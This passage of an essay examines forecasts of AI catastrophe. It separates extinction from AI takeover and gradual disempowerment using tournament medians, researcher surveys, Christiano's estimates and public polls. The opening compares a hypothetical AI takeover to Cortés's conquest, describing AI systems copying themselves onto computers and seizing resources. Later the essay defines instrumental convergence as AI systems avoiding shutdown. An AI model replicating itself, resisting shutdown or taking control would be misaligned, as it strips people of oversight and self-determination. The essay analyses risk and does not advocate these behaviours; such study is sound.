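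Another difference is that AI systems could copy themselves as fast as they could obtain computers, whereas Cortés could not multiply his 500 soldiers and had to find allies. The copies might also cooperate better than Spanish captains, who often fought each other. But they would need data centres and electricity, which people could cut off, at least at first. They might also share a weakness, so that a method that caught one copy would catch them all.

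An AI might not need human subjects, which could make a takeover deadlier and more lasting than a human conquest. But conquerors often attacked partly because they wanted subjects, so an AI that didn't want them would have one less reason to attack. It might still want the land and energy that people use.

Some of these differences suggest a higher rate than the historical one and others a lower rate, so we can't correct it by simply raising or lowering it. The historical rate applies best to coups, where the people involved would have familiar motives and AI would mainly improve their chances. It applies much less well to a takeover by AI systems, because both their motives and their abilities would be new. There is hardly any historical rate to apply to gradual disempowerment, because no society has yet been able to do without most of its people.

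## Forecasts that separate extinction from other AI catastrophes

AI catastrophe has no historical rate, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on people's judgement. Many people have given one, but some were estimating the chance that everyone dies and others the chance that humans lose control.

Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk from AI over the next hundred years includes irrevocable collapse as well as extinction, but in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin calls it a chance of "human extinction". Ord later splits the estimate into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, they won't come through the transition in charge of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

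So Ord's 10% is the chance of losing control, which includes extinction. The chance of extinction alone would be 2.5% if a quarter of AI takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt guesses, and close to 10% if nearly all of them did. Ord's figures also assume that people will work to reduce the dangers. If people kept mostly ignoring them, Ord would put the total risk from all causes at one in three instead of one in six.

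### A tournament that counted deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about extinction separately from other catastrophes. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, describes a contest in several stages among 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers rewarded careful forecasts and explanations that persuaded others. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end of the four-month contest as they had at the start.

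The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

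The experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. Both groups therefore expected that such a catastrophe would probably leave survivors.

However, both definitions depend on deaths. An AI takeover that killed nobody would have counted as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the tournament. Nor would a permanent dictatorship built on AI, gradual disempowerment, or even a takeover that killed 8% of humanity, about 650 million people. The superforecasters were not asked whether people would stay in control, so their 2.13% doesn't mean they were 98% sure of it.

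### Two outcomes in one question

The best-known survey of AI researchers combined extinction with disempowerment in one of its questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

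The survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who thought extinction impossible but permanent disempowerment 30% likely would have answered 30%, as would one who thought extinction 30% likely and ruled out disempowerment among survivors. It is therefore wrong to quote the 5% as AI researchers' estimate of extinction.

The survey also shows how much wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers different versions of the question. One version asked about the same outcome, but only if it came about through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is one of several ways AI could cause it, so the probability can't be higher than for the original question. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the original question, probably because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

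Another question asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. On the questions that mentioned disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave a chance that high. The difference could come from the mention of disempowerment, the question format, or both. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give less to any one of them.

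The survey has many critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that questions framed this way encourage the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who led the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate it because they misunderstand its method. But even with a perfect sample, a rewording that doubles the median would be a reason to treat 5% as a rough figure.

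It is also unclear how much AI researchers know about this subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Only about a fifth of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing how to build a system helps more in judging what it will be able to do than in judging whether people would keep control of it.

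Two older surveys show how much a forecast can depend on the outcome being forecast. In 2008, attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100. In 2021, *Existential risk from AI survey results* surveyed people who worked on AI risk about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was about 20% when the stated cause was too little technical safety research, and about 30% when it was AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. A comment under the results points out that the 2008 question excluded disasters after 2100 and those that people survive. But the surveys also covered different groups, 13 years apart, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

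### Sceptics and worried forecasters

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. In April and May 2023, the two groups discussed their reasons and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

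The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, so their main disagreement was about what would happen after that.

The sceptics and the worried group were much closer when asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction.

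Extra time alone can't explain the sceptics' jump from 0.12% to 30%. If the risk stayed at 0.12% for every 77 years, the period from 2023 to 2100, it would total only about 1.5% over a thousand years. The sceptics must have thought either that the wider harms were far more likely than an existential catastrophe, or that most of the danger would come after 2100. For the worried group, a constant risk of 20% every 77 years would exceed 90% over a thousand years, but they gave only 40%, even with the wider harms included. They seem to have expected most of the danger to come early, and people who got through it to be much safer.

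The institute changed both the period and the outcome, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A question about the wider harms by 2100 would have separated their effects.

Neither question covers disempowerment well. The question about 2100 defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year. Permanent AI control of a large and prosperous population would not meet that definition, and it would count under the thousand-year question only if the people were miserable.

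### Christiano's separate figures

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, published one of the few sets of estimates that separate these outcomes. He did so because people kept confusing his estimate of how likely a bad future was with his estimate of how many people would die. His figures for deaths and lasting damage cover the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

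| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged in any of these ways | 46% |

The 11% is part of the 22%, so the total is 22 plus 9 plus 15, or 46%. On these figures, half of all takeovers would leave most people alive, as would all the cases in the 15%. These outcomes account for 26 of the 46 points, so more than half of the danger Christiano saw was in futures that most people would survive. He didn't claim much precision, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

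It makes more sense to compare Christiano's 11% for a takeover that kills most people with the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe than to compare his 46% with their 0.38% for extinction, because the 46% covers every way of ruining the future and extinction is only one. His 11% is about five times the superforecasters' 2.13% and close to the experts' 12%, while his 46% is about 120 times the 0.38%. The match isn't exact, since Christiano counted only disasters that killed more than half of humanity and the tournament counted any that killed more than a tenth.

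In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much more urgent warning. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to 12 months (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

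Christiano again treated loss of control and deaths separately. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, and added that even if nobody did, a takeover would end human self-determination. He gave no separate probability for extinction. The subheading on Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the quotes beneath it, though Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

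Christiano's estimates depend on what developers do. He said that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if they continued as fast as possible. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk of takeover over that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He said he was speaking as a private citizen.

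A steady 10% risk per year would come to 27% over three years, while a 50% risk over three years equals about 21% per year. Christiano's two estimates are consistent if the risk rises after the first year, as he expects, or if the 50% applies only to a reckless race. Quoting either estimate without its conditions could make him seem twice or half as worried as he was.

### Surveys and headlines since 2025

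Pollsters have also asked the public about extinction and loss of control separately. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes YouGov's October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Of these, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. At least one in ten therefore thought loss of control likely but not destruction. We can't convert these answers into probabilities, because people rated likelihood in words and the questions gave no date.

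Researchers have also begun to list these dangers separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has one category for the loss of human agency and another for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. Nearly half of the experts named each as an area they worked on. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular AI panel how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions over the next 20 years, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. That question is closer to gradual disempowerment than any count of deaths is. Both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

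When surveys ask for a probability, though, they still tend to combine extinction with other outcomes. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Before the talks at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% for much the same outcome, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers in the earlier survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also lists a change in the wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and two years of fast progress in AI. With so many differences, the comparison is very weak evidence of whether opinion has shifted.

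News reports often drop the distinction even when the speaker has made it. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic warned publicly of human extinction. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, implies that others agreed about extinction, but Christiano described a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Some researchers did mean extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI would lead to it at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, as Greenblatt believes, a 10% chance of extinction would imply about a 40% chance of takeover.

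### Should we trust low estimates?

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it for what is new. For extinction, the obvious base rate comes from the survival record, which implies a natural risk of at most roughly 0.1% per century at the looser standard of evidence. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI is only about four times that limit. If they started from the record and adjusted upwards, they may have adjusted too little, because the record doesn't cover AI.

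The published medians don't show whether the forecasters reasoned this way. They may have thought that killing everyone on Earth is very hard, as Vermeer argues, without relying on humanity's 200,000-year survival record. The sceptics' 30% for wider harms over a thousand years fits either explanation. Even if forecasters did rely on the survival record, it would give them no reason to assign a similarly low probability to disempowerment.

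High estimates may be biased too. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work in AI safety or attend talks about it, so a survey of either group will show a lot of worry whatever the true risk is.

A more serious reason to doubt the superforecasters is that they have been wrong about AI itself. Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI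 seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Not every forecast was so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was 40% for a very hard mathematics test, against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low for a test of cybersecurity skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. That success is relevant here because it concerned AI's effects on society rather than its capabilities.

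The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it arrives. Mistakes about progress mostly affect the first number. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave powerful AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrived, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The product is 0.01%, the same as the superforecasters' median. If the forecaster now thinks arrival by 2030 is 50% likely, the estimate should rise fiftyfold, to 0.5%. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 are therefore badly out of date.

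The correction makes little difference to the forecast for 2100. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then, and raising that to 100% would lift their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate is low almost entirely because they think powerful AI is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe if it is built, and benchmark scores and revenue don't directly test that judgement.

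Faster progress could still change the second part. It leaves less time to find ways of controlling AI systems or to pass laws, so someone who was counting on decades of preparation should now be more worried. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised by AI's abilities might also reasonably be less sure of its limits, including whether it could defeat human resistance. I think this is a good reason to distrust figures as low as 0.12%, but we can't use it to work out how much higher they should be.

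A good record of forecasting AI progress doesn't make someone a reliable judge of catastrophe. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were among the most accurate forecasters, though they expected AI to improve slightly faster than it did. They know what their companies are about to release, which helps them predict next year's systems but helps much less in predicting whether people would keep control of far more powerful ones. They also have a financial interest in the answer to that second question. Forecasters can learn from wrong forecasts about benchmarks within months, but they will never get such feedback on extinction, and after a permanent loss of control it would come too late to use.
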